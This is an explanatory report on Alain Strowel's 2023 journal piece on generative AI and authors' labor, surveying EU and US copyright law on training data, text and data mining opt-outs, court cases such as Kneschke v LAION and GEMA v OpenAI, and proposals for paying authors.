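# Alain Strowel's "ChatGPT and Generative AI Tools: Theft of Intellectual Labor?" (2023)

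## What does Strowel's piece say, and who has cited it?

*ChatGPT and Generative AI Tools: Theft of Intellectual Labor?* (2023) is a four-page comment by the Belgian copyright scholar Alain Strowel on how companies gather the material they use to build tools such as ChatGPT. It appeared in volume 54, issue 4, of the *International Review of Intellectual Property and Competition Law* (IIC), a Springer journal. Strowel is a professor at UCLouvain and at Saint-Louis University in Brussels, and has been a member of the Brussels bar since 1988. According to IPdigIT, a website on intellectual property and digital technology, he is also a partner in the law firm Pierstone and has written studies for the European Commission, including one from 2021 on AI tools in the creative sectors.

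The piece is probably an opinion rather than an editorial. Its file name in UCLouvain's repository includes "Opinion", which is a category IIC uses. The journal labels Lee's *United Kingdom Copyright Decisions and Legislative Developments 2023* (2024) "Opinion" and Geiger's *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI* (2024) "Article".

This account of the contents is based on the two-sentence abstract. According to it, Strowel's piece reviews the issues that data scraping raises in the development of generative AI tools. It focuses on the debate and court cases in the EU and the US, including the text and data mining exception and the opt-out.

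### How training uses other people's text

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on very large collections of existing material. OpenAI, a US company, released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it passed one million users in five days. ChatGPT uses a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. The program picks one of these words, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

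To train a language model, engineers collect text, filter it, put it in a uniform format and convert the words into lists of numbers. The model then receives a passage with the continuation hidden and predicts the next word. A training program compares the prediction with the word the author wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more likely. After billions of such steps, the model can write fluent prose. The program compares every prediction with an author's choice of word, which is perhaps the most literal sense in which authors' labor goes into the product.

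*ChatGPT Unravelled* (André, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Namur, lists five collections of text used to train ChatGPT. The first is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of the web, which includes more than 19 million pages from blogspot.com and 13 million from wordpress.com. The second, WebText2, consists of pages linked in posts with more than three upvotes on the forum Reddit. The third is English Wikipedia. Less is known about the other two, Books1 and Books2, which may derive from BookCorpus, a set of about 7,000 freely available books. The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad, who sued OpenAI in June 2023, put the figures at around 63,000 and 294,000 titles, about fifty times as many in total, and alleged that Books2 came from pirate libraries. Downloading pirated books would be morally worse than downloading free ones, whether or not either is legal.

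Data scraping is the automatic copying of material from websites in bulk. A scraper is a program that saves a page's content, then follows the links and does the same on the next page. Cleaning and merging the data creates more copies. In a 2020 submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office, which André quotes, OpenAI wrote that training "necessarily involves first making copies of the data to be analyzed". OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that copying happens at this stage, but they disagree about whether the copier needs permission and whether anyone should be paid.

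It is harder to say whether the finished model still contains copies. A model consists of numbers, not files, yet it can reproduce some works. André describes two experiments with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) took the 350,000 images that occurred most often in the training data, generated 500 images for each, and found 109 that the program had reproduced almost exactly. That is about three in ten thousand, and the researchers had chosen these images because repetition makes memorisation more likely. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues (2022) used a looser test, close resemblance. They used 9,000 random captions from the training data as prompts, and 170 of the results, or 1.9%, resembled their originals. By these figures, exact reproduction happens but is rare, and most works leave no copy that such tests can recover.

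### The legal terms

Copyright gives an author exclusive rights to permit or forbid uses of a work, and so to set a price for them. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* gives the usual economic argument that nobody would rationally bear the cost and uncertainty of creating without such protection, and that the holder of the right can still license others to build on the work. The right to control copying is broad. Under the Belgian statute, which Cabay (2025) quotes at length in *L'IA et le droit d'auteur*, only the author may reproduce a work or authorise its reproduction, directly or indirectly, temporarily or permanently, in whole or in part. On that wording, even a copy stored briefly on a server is a reproduction.

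Legislators then carve out exceptions. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has one for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. The definition is wide enough that *Balancing Security and Privacy* applies it to software that distinguishes bots from human visitors to a website. Articles 3 and 4 permit copying for TDM without the right holder's consent, under certain conditions. Article 3 covers scientific research. Article 4 is general, but a right holder can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine a work. For online material, the directive gives the example of a machine-readable reservation, which could be a signal in a website's code that a scraper can detect. Whether training generative AI counts as TDM under the directive is contested.

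US law has fair use, an open-ended defence to copyright infringement. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken and the effect on the work's market. Strowel (2025) points out in *The risks of AI slop and AI model collapse* that the EU, the UK, Australia and many other countries have no such defence. An AI company in Europe must therefore get permission or show that its copying falls under a listed exception, while one in the US can argue that its use was fair in the circumstances, so the same scraping can be lawful in the US but unlawful in Europe.

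The remaining terms concern money:

- A **remuneration right** is a right to be paid for a use, without the power to forbid it when it stands alone.
- A **levy** is a charge set by law on a product, service or activity and shared out among authors. European countries have long had such charges for private copying. An EU directive of 2001 lets them allow people to copy works for their own use, provided that right holders receive fair compensation.
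- A **collective management organisation** is a body that licenses works or collects money for many authors at once. The French music society Sacem is one.

These instruments appear in later proposals. Martin Senftleben argued for a levy in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), and Geiger argued for a remuneration right. None of the three terms occurs in the abstract of Strowel's 2023 piece.

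### The charge in the title

Strowel's title is odd for a copyright lawyer, because copyright does not protect labor as such. According to Cabay, a work must have a form that others can identify precisely and objectively, and it must be original, meaning that it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects free and creative choices. Geiger likewise argues, from human rights law, that creativity rather than investment should trigger protection. A poet who writes four lines in five minutes therefore very likely has copyright in them, while a historian who spends a month checking a list of dates has no copyright in the dates.

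"Theft of intellectual labor" is therefore a different charge from copyright infringement, and in some respects a wider one. A company could profit from years of other people's research by extracting only the facts, without infringing copyright. "Theft" is also imprecise, because a thief deprives the owner of the thing taken, while a scraper leaves the work in place. The author may lose control over the work, payment for it, or readers who use the AI tool instead. It is unclear from the abstract which of these losses Strowel had in mind. The abstract contains no definition of "intellectual labor", estimate of the value taken or proposal for payment. The title is a question that the abstract does not answer, so neither supports reporting that Strowel called AI training theft.

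The abstract makes clear that the focus is on scraping, the input side, which is a broader legal subject than copyright. As the first lawsuits over training data were beginning, the Kluwer Copyright Blog published a summary of another article on scraping, built around *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a US case about a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. That article argues that the case shows important differences between US and European law, in criminal law and data protection as well as in intellectual property. Newer suits were closer to the charge of theft in Strowel's title. In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued the companies behind three image services over the copying of billions of images. Strowel's abstract refers to court cases in the EU and the US but names none, so it is unclear whether he discusses either of these.

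Others made similar accusations that year, with fewer reservations. On 24 January 2023 the Flemish newspaper *De Standaard* ran a column by P. Goethals titled "De grootste intellectuele hold-up uit de geschiedenis" (the greatest intellectual hold-up in history). In May an essay in America Magazine (2023) called ChatGPT and similar programs "the highest form of separating laborers from the fruit of their labor", and complained that nobody had asked the writers for permission. There is no sign of a link between that essay and Strowel. He does cite the column, in note 43 of his 2025 article, followed by "See also" and his own 2023 piece, so he evidently regards the two as companions. He may still have come to the subject independently of the column.

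### Citations

A search of European articles, theses and reports found only one citation of the 2023 piece, the self-citation in note 43, and none in an official report. That citation is weak because it is a "see also" reference, which points the reader to related material without using it to support a particular claim.

Three academic works that might have been expected to list Strowel's piece do not. André's thesis, written at a Belgian university in the same year, covers almost the same subject. Its bibliography lists two other works by Strowel, a 2006 article on infringement and a 2022 book on European copyright in the digital transition. André cites the book to support the view that text generated by ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with the requirement of originality, which is a question about outputs, not scraping. The 2023 piece was at most a few months old when André was finishing the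 thesis, so its absence there means little.

Geiger's article appeared in IIC a year later and deals at length with training on protected works and with payment to authors. Its long reference list has no entry for Strowel.

Cabay's report is the most telling of the three. It is the Belgian contribution to a 2025 academic congress, not a government document, and it surveys what Belgian scholars have written on AI and copyright. Cabay has co-written and co-edited work with Strowel and almost certainly knows what he publishes. The bibliography includes the 2022 book, a 2018 chapter on the reproduction right, and a 2021 chapter on AI and text and data mining that Strowel wrote with Rossana Ducato. Cabay uses the 2021 chapter to support the point that researchers who mine computer programs might also rely on an older exception for studying how software works.

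Three reference lists are a small sample, and other works may well cite the piece. Citations are also an imperfect guide to influence, because people repeat arguments without citing them and cite works that had no effect on their views. One plain explanation for Cabay's omission of the piece is that a scholar looking for something by Strowel to cite on text and data mining already had a full chapter from 2021.

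## Does European copyright law treat AI training as taking from authors?

European law treats copying for AI training as a use of authors' works, but permits much of it without consent or payment unless the right holder has opted out. Courts are still deciding how much copying the law permits.

"Theft" is the wrong legal word for training AI on a novel, since the novelist still has the book and the copyright. Copyright infringement doesn't require such a loss, only that someone copied protected expression without permission and outside any exception. A court hearing a copyright case about scraping therefore never has to decide whether the scraper stole anything.

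The title's word "labor" also fits EU copyright law poorly. In *Football Dataco v Yahoo* (C-604/10, 2012), the companies behind the English and Scottish football leagues claimed copyright in their annual fixture lists, which took considerable skill and work to draw up. The EU Court of Justice held that skill and labor do not justify copyright in a database unless the author also made free and creative choices in selecting or arranging its contents.

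Anyone may take the dates from a historian's work, but a developer has to copy the page to get them, including the historian's sentences, which copyright protects. Much of the European dispute is about whether this intermediate copy should count as taking when the developer only wanted the patterns in it.

### The case for the charge

In December 2023 OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train the leading models of the time without copyrighted material, because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including forum posts. It said that books old enough to be out of copyright would not be enough. This supports authors' argument that developers depend on their work. Developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, but apart from a few deals with publishers, OpenAI had neither asked writers for permission nor paid them for the writing it said it needed.

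The product then competes with the people who supplied the input. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the EU Court of Justice), writes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that AI output that mimics human work raises fundamental questions about the future of people who make their living from such work.

The charge faces two difficulties. First, OpenAI needs copyrighted works in bulk, but it does not need any particular one. A model trained without one novel would be practically the same, so a novelist bargaining alone has almost no leverage. Second, competition is not in itself a wrong. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, lists among the premises of Szpunar's opinion that copyright does not protect against competition as such. Novelists also learn from their rivals' books, though they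 normally buy or borrow them first. The complaint about payment holds up best, and in Europe the answer to it depends largely on Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive.

### How Articles 3 and 4 work

Take a company that wants to copy web pages under Article 4 to train a language model.

The company must have lawful access. A page that anyone can open normally meets this condition. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, for Szpunar, the condition rules out obviously illegal sources, including pirate sites and shadow libraries. If OpenAI's Books2 collection came from such libraries, as Tremblay and Awad alleged, a European court that followed Szpunar would not apply the exception to it.

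The copying must also be for mining. Article 4 is an exception to the right to control copying. It does not permit showing the work to the public, so it does not cover printing a song for a chatbot's users.

The directive lets the company keep its copies for as long as the mining requires, but sets no fixed period. A developer will argue that it needs the training set again for the next model, though it would be harder to justify keeping everything it ever scraped indefinitely.

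Finally, the exception applies only if the right holder has not opted out. If the right holder has validly reserved their rights, the company needs a licence.

Article 3 gives broader permission to a smaller group, namely universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. They too need lawful access, but right holders cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids the mining has no effect. Researchers may also keep their copies, stored securely, so that others can verify the results.

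The opt-out can be hard to apply when a work appears on more than one site. Suppose a publisher puts the first chapter of a novel on its own site with a machine-readable reservation, and a magazine runs the same chapter online with the publisher's permission but without a reservation. If a scraper skips the publisher's page and copies the magazine's, it is unclear whether the publisher has opted out.

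The publisher can argue that the reservation applies to every copy of the chapter, because Article 4 refers to right holders reserving the use of their works and does not mention particular web addresses. The developer can answer that a right holder must make the reservation in an appropriate manner, and that a signal on a page the scraper never copied is not appropriate. The directive does not settle the point. In future the publisher could require every licensee to carry the same signal, but it could not require this of a reader who pastes the chapter into a forum. That copy may not be lawfully accessible, but the scraper cannot easily detect this, and the publisher will probably never learn of the copying.

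### Does the exception cover generative AI?

Wolters Kluwer's *Protecting creatives or impeding progress*, a February 2023 post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, argues that the directive's definition of TDM clearly covers machine learning, which relies heavily on correlations in the training data. According to the post, the legislators knew this, since the European Parliament's summary of the directive gave the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence as the purpose of Article 4. Strowel's chapter with Rossana Ducato offers some support for this, since it shows that copyright lawyers were already discussing AI and TDM together in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

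But someone could foresee machine learning without foreseeing ChatGPT. A researcher who mines medical papers for drug interactions produces a finding, which nobody reads as a substitute for the papers, whereas a language model produces more text of the kind it trained on. In *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, Nicola Lucchi finds that the way companies train generative AI does not match what the TDM exceptions provide for. Lucchi calls for harmonised opt-outs, more transparency and fair licensing.

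The Kluwer post also relies on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that trained models contain no copies of the works and that memorisation is an extreme outlier. If a model does store a work, the developer has done more than analyse it, and the argument from the definition is much weaker.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 supports the wider reading. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4 of the copyright directive. This requirement would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training at all. However, it does not prove that Article 4 covers every act of training, because a provider could also need the policy for the scraping that comes first.

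Copyright is territorial, so a developer that makes all its copies in the US may not have infringed copyright in Europe. Under a recital in the Act, a provider selling in the EU should respect the opt-out wherever it trained the model. A recital explains the law but is not binding like an article.

Article 53(1)(d) also requires developers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. A publisher can learn from this summary which large sources a developer used, but it does not list individual works, so a novelist will often be unable to find out whether a particular book was included. Neither provision gives authors any money, but both help indirectly, because a right holder who knows more about the copying can more easily enforce an opt-out or negotiate a licence.

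### Do opt-outs give authors bargaining power?

According to the Kluwer post, the opt-out gives creators bargaining power because they can withhold their works and then set terms for releasing them. The post acknowledges that a lone creator has little hope of doing this against companies that train on internet-scale data, and recommends that creators organise. It also describes an advantage that authors' groups tend to overlook, which is that the writing of people who do not mind mining stays available without any action on their part.

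In practice, many right holders have objected in a form that scrapers do not recognise. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited about 14,000 web domains that supply common training collections. In C4, one of these collections, about 5% of the text came from sites that had closed it to scrapers through robots.txt, a small file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. Among the most important and best-maintained sources, the share was 28%. Sites' terms of service, which are written for people, restricted 45% of the text in C4. These figures also cover sites rather than authors, and a writer who publishes on somebody else's platform usually cannot edit its robots.txt file. A reservation made today also does not affect a model that a company trained last year.

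In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise between free mining and a duty to license every item, but says that it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations of rights to work. Biga also acknowledges that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for the owners of the data.

Refusal can also harm a publisher. Szpunar describes press publishers as having a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that Szpunar's opinion also contains evidence against this. Szpunar notes there that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may damage its place in the search results. Most publishers depend on Google more than it depends on any one of them. Schrepel's objection is strong for news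 that a chatbot looks up on demand, but weaker for training when the developer uses a separate scraper that a site can block without blocking the developer's other bots.

### The European cases

*Kneschke v LAION* concerns a training set built by LAION, a German non-profit association that wanted a free collection of images paired with descriptions. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION took a list of image addresses from an existing US dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and published the remaining 5.85 billion pairs of addresses and descriptions, without the images. One of the downloaded images was a preview of a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke. The stock agency that displayed it had forbidden access by "automated programs,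 applets, bots or the like".

Kneschke lost in Hamburg in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The appeal court agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without consent, but held that Germany's versions of both TDM exceptions covered the copying. It reasoned that comparing a picture with its caption is already an analysis that yields information, so it did not need to decide whether training a generative model counts as mining. The agency's ban failed because it was in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not shown that software could read it as a reservation in the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copies. Language models now read terms of service without difficulty, so a court considering a download from 2026 could reasonably uphold the same ban.

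The court also accepted LAION as a research organisation, even though commercial developers can use its dataset. LAION publishes links, so a company that trains on the pictures must download them itself and needs its own exception or licence for those copies. This narrows the loophole that authors may see, in which a non-profit collects works under Article 3, where nobody can opt out, and companies benefit.

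heise's *AI Training* reports that the Hamburg judges allowed a further appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. On 9 September, Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to send the case to the EU Court of Justice, with questions about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision.

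*GEMA v OpenAI* reached the opposite result on different facts. GEMA, the German society that collects money for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued because ChatGPT could reproduce substantial parts of song lyrics from GEMA's repertoire. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found infringement both in the model and in its answers. The court also granted an injunction, ordered disclosure and left damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. OpenAI argued that the text and data mining (TDM) exception covered the training. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court rejected this argument because memorising a text serves no mining purpose and leaves a copy in the model.

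It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. If it concerns only memorised works, it helps the writers of famous songs, which appear on thousands of web pages, but does little for a novelist whose book cannot be recovered from the model. The editors' headnote in Bavaria's official legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), gives a broader version, in which the exception covers copying to build the training set but not copying during training. On that reading, a developer could lawfully assemble a library but would need permission to train on it. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, as MME (2026) reports, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

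*Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) is the first generative AI case before the EU Court of Justice, whose Grand Chamber heard the parties on 10 March 2026, according to Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites. One of them reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Google's chatbot Gemini later summarised the article for a user. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, points out that Gemini supplied the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned, and that Like Company does not claim copyright. It relies on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers.

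Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises it. Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answers them anyway, concluding that the TDM exception, as a rule, permits the use of protected works to train a language model. The press publishers' right can still apply when a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, if the chatbot bypassed a technical barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The right does not cover the facts in an article, even though it exists to protect publishers' investment.

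The most important part of the opinion for authors is how it deals with their losses. Under EU law, exceptions to copyright must pass a "three-step test". They must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the right holder. By Schrepel's account, Szpunar, the highest-ranking European legal adviser to have considered the question, accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. He nevertheless concludes that the exception passes the test and regards training as lawful.

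The opinion does not bind the Court, whose judges are still deliberating, and Szpunar calls some of his views on training provisional. The Court may well say nothing about training. Copyright scholars have asked it to be careful, and the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* describes the case as factually murky. A win for right holders would not necessarily benefit authors. The European Copyright Society fears that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while the questions of creators' consent and share of the revenue remain unresolved.

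### The United States

American judges applying fair use have also reached mixed results. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled for AI companies, in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, though the judge in the Meta case said that training on protected works without permission would often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling leaves open whether training generative AI is fair use. Anthropic had won on the training itself, but it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the biggest payment so far, over obtaining pirated books. That settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported that November in *Where US Courts Stand on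 AI Training*.

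## How could authors be paid?

Strowel returned to the subject in the October 2025 issue of Pin Code, a Luxembourg law journal, in the article that cites his 2023 piece. This time he proposed two changes to copyright law to help authors get paid. The first is standard metadata, meaning machine-readable records of who owns which rights in a work, which would make exclusive rights easier to exercise. The second is a remuneration right that authors and performers cannot waive.

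Neither measure would do much for authors without the other. Suppose an illustrator sells a publisher all rights in a set of drawings for a single fee. When an AI company later wants a licence, it uses good metadata to find the publisher, who keeps the money. Strowel cites several studies of such "buyout" contracts in his notes, including one that Carre, Le Cam and Macrez wrote for the European Parliament in 2023. If the illustrator had a right to payment that could not be signed away, she would receive some money regardless of the contract. But that right alone would not let anyone keep a work out of a training set or hold out for a better price.

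The worry about contracts is well founded. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, another study for the Parliament, cites research showing that publishers and other intermediaries take a large share of copyright revenue. EU law has protected metadata about rights ("rights-management information") since 2001, but Strowel concedes that systems using it never took off, partly because different companies built closed ones. A common standard might fix that for new works, but it would help less with old ones. According to a 2010 estimate that Peukert cites, nobody can identify or find the owners of about 13% of EU books still in copyright.

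Strowel has a personal interest in both measures. He co-founded the Estonian company Valunode with Philippe Rixhon and is its legal counsel. Valunode is building a marketplace where right holders declare their works and receive certificates of machine-readable rights data, so a law that relied on such data could bring it customers. The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Arrêt n° 98/2024* (2024) lists Strowel as counsel for the authors' societies SACD, SCAM and deAUTEURS in a case about a remuneration right much like the one he proposes. The article's notes disclose his role at Valunode but not his role in the case. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and Strowel also criticises organisations of the kind he represented. He writes in one note that some collective management organisations have been opaque, inefficient or even corrupt, and that a new right should come with better governance.

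### Do developers need fresh human work?

Strowel also argues that paying authors is in developers' own interest. If models get worse when they train on machine-written text, developers need people to keep writing and should want to pay them for it.

The best-known evidence comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 Nature paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and the output eventually turned to nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

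Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which Strowel also cites. They objected that nobody throws away the old data. In their experiments, models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to the real data. They also proved this for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If the data are replaced each time, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64.

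This weakens Strowel's argument considerably. To avoid collapse, a developer has to keep the human writing it already has, but it doesn't have to pay for more. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, even as machine-written text has spread across the web. Developers need new writing to keep up with events, but much of what they need from it is facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) describe a "curse of precision". The better an AI model is, the more writers rely on it, so their work becomes more alike and the next model learns from less varied material. In their mathematical model, the AI's performance can decline even if the developer keeps buying new human work. This result is theoretical, but if it holds in practice, money alone would not be enough to maintain performance, because a developer could pay thousands of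 people for work they had all written with the same chatbot.

There is better evidence that people contribute less. Peukert reviews four studies of stock-photo platforms, which used different methods and covered different periods but point to a fall in human contributions of around 20%, for instance after the platform Unsplash released images for commercial AI use. Several other studies found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, dropped markedly after ChatGPT appeared. Much of that decline probably happened because the site lost readers, and paying contributors would not necessarily bring those readers back.

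### Three ways to collect the money

Strowel lists statutory licensing, levies on output and extended collective licensing as possible ways to pay authors. They differ mainly in what triggers payment and how much control authors keep.

In *The Forgotten Creator* (2024), Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia propose a statutory remuneration right for training. The law would let developers copy works for training but require them to pay the authors.

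In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025) proposes leaving training free and charging companies when they put a generative AI system on the market. The proposal follows an existing rule for recorded music, which lets broadcasters play a record without the performer's permission but requires them to pay. Companies would owe a levy if their system can produce work that might replace human work. As a test, Senftleben suggests asking whether the output would count as original if a person had made it.

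Under extended collective licensing, an organisation that represents many authors in a field can also license the works of non-members, unless they object. Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on 19 November 2024 that would have allowed such licences for developing general-purpose AI models. It withdrew the draft in January 2025 after creators' groups opposed it.

| Design | Who pays | For what | Who receives the money | Can authors refuse the use? |
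|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and Iaia's remuneration right | AI developers | Training on protected works | Authors, through collective management organisations | No |
| Senftleben's levy | Providers of generative AI | Output that could replace human work | Authors' social and cultural funds, or authors by type of work | No |
| Extended collective licence | Developers that take the licence | The uses it covers, such as training | Members and non-members of the organisation | Yes, by opting out |

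In an invented example, a country charges a 2% levy on €100 million of AI revenue and shares the resulting €2 million equally among 100,000 authors. Each author gets €20, before administrative costs. Paying each of them €1,000 would require €5 billion of revenue at the same rate.

Senftleben reports that the US copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson objects to collective schemes in general. She argues that administration would use up much of the money because there are billions of works, that individual payments would be very modest, and that charges in many countries could make AI too expensive for smaller developers. Senftleben answers that nobody needs to trace each work. Collecting societies could divide the money by type of work, perhaps using data on what users ask for, and pay it out with the royalties they already distribute. Providers would owe money only in countries where they earn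 revenue.

Societies could also spend the money on grants and cultural projects. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the EU Court of Justice accepted such indirect payment for Austria's levy on private copying, provided that the funds actually benefit the people entitled to compensation and do not discriminate against foreigners. In the invented example, €2 million would pay for 100 grants of €20,000, each of which could give a novelist most of a year to write. This may be good cultural policy, but it is a strange way to compensate people whose own books were copied, because 99.9% of the authors would get nothing.

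### The Parliament's economic study

Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, uses a mathematical model of how training data make AI valuable to compare four policies. Its central formula is A = σ^γ × D × μ^m. A is the value of AI to its users, D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of those works that developers may use. The exponent γ sets how much A falls when developers may not use some of the works. μ is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace outdated ones, capped at 1, and the exponent m sets how much a shortage of new works lowers A.

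Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stock of 1,000 works loses a tenth of its value each year. Creators must then produce 100 new works a year to maintain it. If they produce only 80, μ is 0.8, and if m is 1, the value of AI falls by a fifth. A royalty can pay for the missing 20 works, but it also raises prices for users.

Peukert used figures from earlier research in the model where available, added up the annual gains to users, AI firms and creators, and subtracted the costs of extra creation and administration. A statutory licence, under which developers may use everything at a rate set by a public authority, produced the highest net gain, at $98.8 billion. A market in which developers must negotiate licences produced $84.6 billion, an exception without payment $79.8 billion, and an exception with an opt-out $73.9 billion. The opt-out version, which resembles Article 4, does worst because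 opt-outs remove works from the stock while nobody pays for new ones.

In Peukert's study, creators receive about $2.2 billion under the statutory licence, but nearly all of it covers the cost of making additional works, and they keep $3 million in total. In the licensing market they keep $32.2 billion. Users get most of the benefit of the statutory licence, but they also bear most of the cost of royalties through higher prices. Peukert says the aim is to secure future work, not to pay for existing works for their own sake, so the study does not address the complaint that companies took labor authors had already done.

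Much also depends on m. If freshness did not matter, m would be zero, royalties would bring no benefit, and an exception without payment would be the best policy. Peukert acknowledges that reliable evidence on m is scarce, and describes the dollar figures as illustrations of the mechanism, not policy advice. The ranking is more useful than the amounts, but it rests on the same doubtful premise as Strowel's appeal to developers. Peukert adds that a royalty set slightly too high does less harm than one set slightly too low.

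### Objections to paying through copyright

Dai and colleagues argue that strong individual rights would fail even if every author could find a buyer at no cost, because a few large AI firms can hold prices down and because works overlap. Someone who sells one photograph of the Eiffel Tower, for example, has sold part of what a model could learn from every other photograph of it. The buyer pays only for what each work adds, while its maker bears the full cost of producing it. Creators of original work lose the most relative to what would be best for society, because firms prefer representative data. Dai and colleagues call this the "originality penalty".

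This is a serious problem for the metadata half of Strowel's plan. Metadata make it cheaper to find owners and agree terms, but in this model expensive negotiation does not cause the failure. The remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and divides the money according to what each contributes to society, which sounds much like a well-run collective management organisation. However, the model assumes that the intermediary has full information and always acts in creators' interests. Strowel's remark about opaque and corrupt collecting societies is a reason to doubt that.

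Others consider copyright the wrong tool. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, argues that copyright law, which was designed to encourage creativity, is poorly equipped for generative AI. The objection is strongest against a levy on output, since an AI-generated picture may contain nobody's protected expression. Senftleben replies with an idea from the German scholar Adolf Dietz, who proposed in 1990 that living authors as a group should share in the income from works whose copyright has expired. On that view, copyright can support authors collectively even when nobody has copied a particular work.

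A government could instead support authors from general taxation. Strowel accepts that a scheme could operate outside copyright, but says this would put the burden on states. Senftleben worries that officials would favour some kinds of art over others, whereas authors' societies can set their own rules. Both points are reasonable, but they concern who should control the money and do not show that authors have a copyright claim to it.

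Senftleben himself objects to charging for training. Developers could train in the US or Japan, where the rules are more permissive, and European authors would then go unpaid and have their work left out of the models. The AI Act is meant to prevent this by extending European opt-outs to training abroad, but Senftleben thinks that could keep good products out of Europe. He gives the example of a Japanese start-up that lawfully trains a manga generator at home but needs a second model for Europe.

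A levy on European revenue avoids much of this problem, because companies cannot reduce it by training elsewhere. Peukert is less worried about charges on training than Senftleben is, at least where European users want AI that works well with their languages and culture, because foreign firms then have a commercial reason to use European works. That reason is probably stronger for German news than for generic stock photographs.

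### The Belgian test case

Belgium already has remuneration rights like those Strowel wants, but they cover streaming and online platforms rather than AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Additional Remuneration Rights for Online Streaming on Reference to the CJEU*, a 2022 law gives authors and performers one right to remuneration from services such as Netflix and Spotify and another from platforms such as YouTube. Both arise when the author transfers the exclusive rights. A screenwriter who has sold a script to a producer can still claim money from the streaming service through a collective management organisation.

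Google, Spotify, Meta, the Belgian streaming service Streamz and several record companies asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul parts of the law. Google complained that platforms would need two agreements for the same content and might pay twice, because their licences with producers already include money for authors. On 26 September 2024 the court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice (*Streamz*, C-663/24). The European Copyright Society's *The Validity of the Residual Right of Remuneration* argues that such rights are lawful under EU law.

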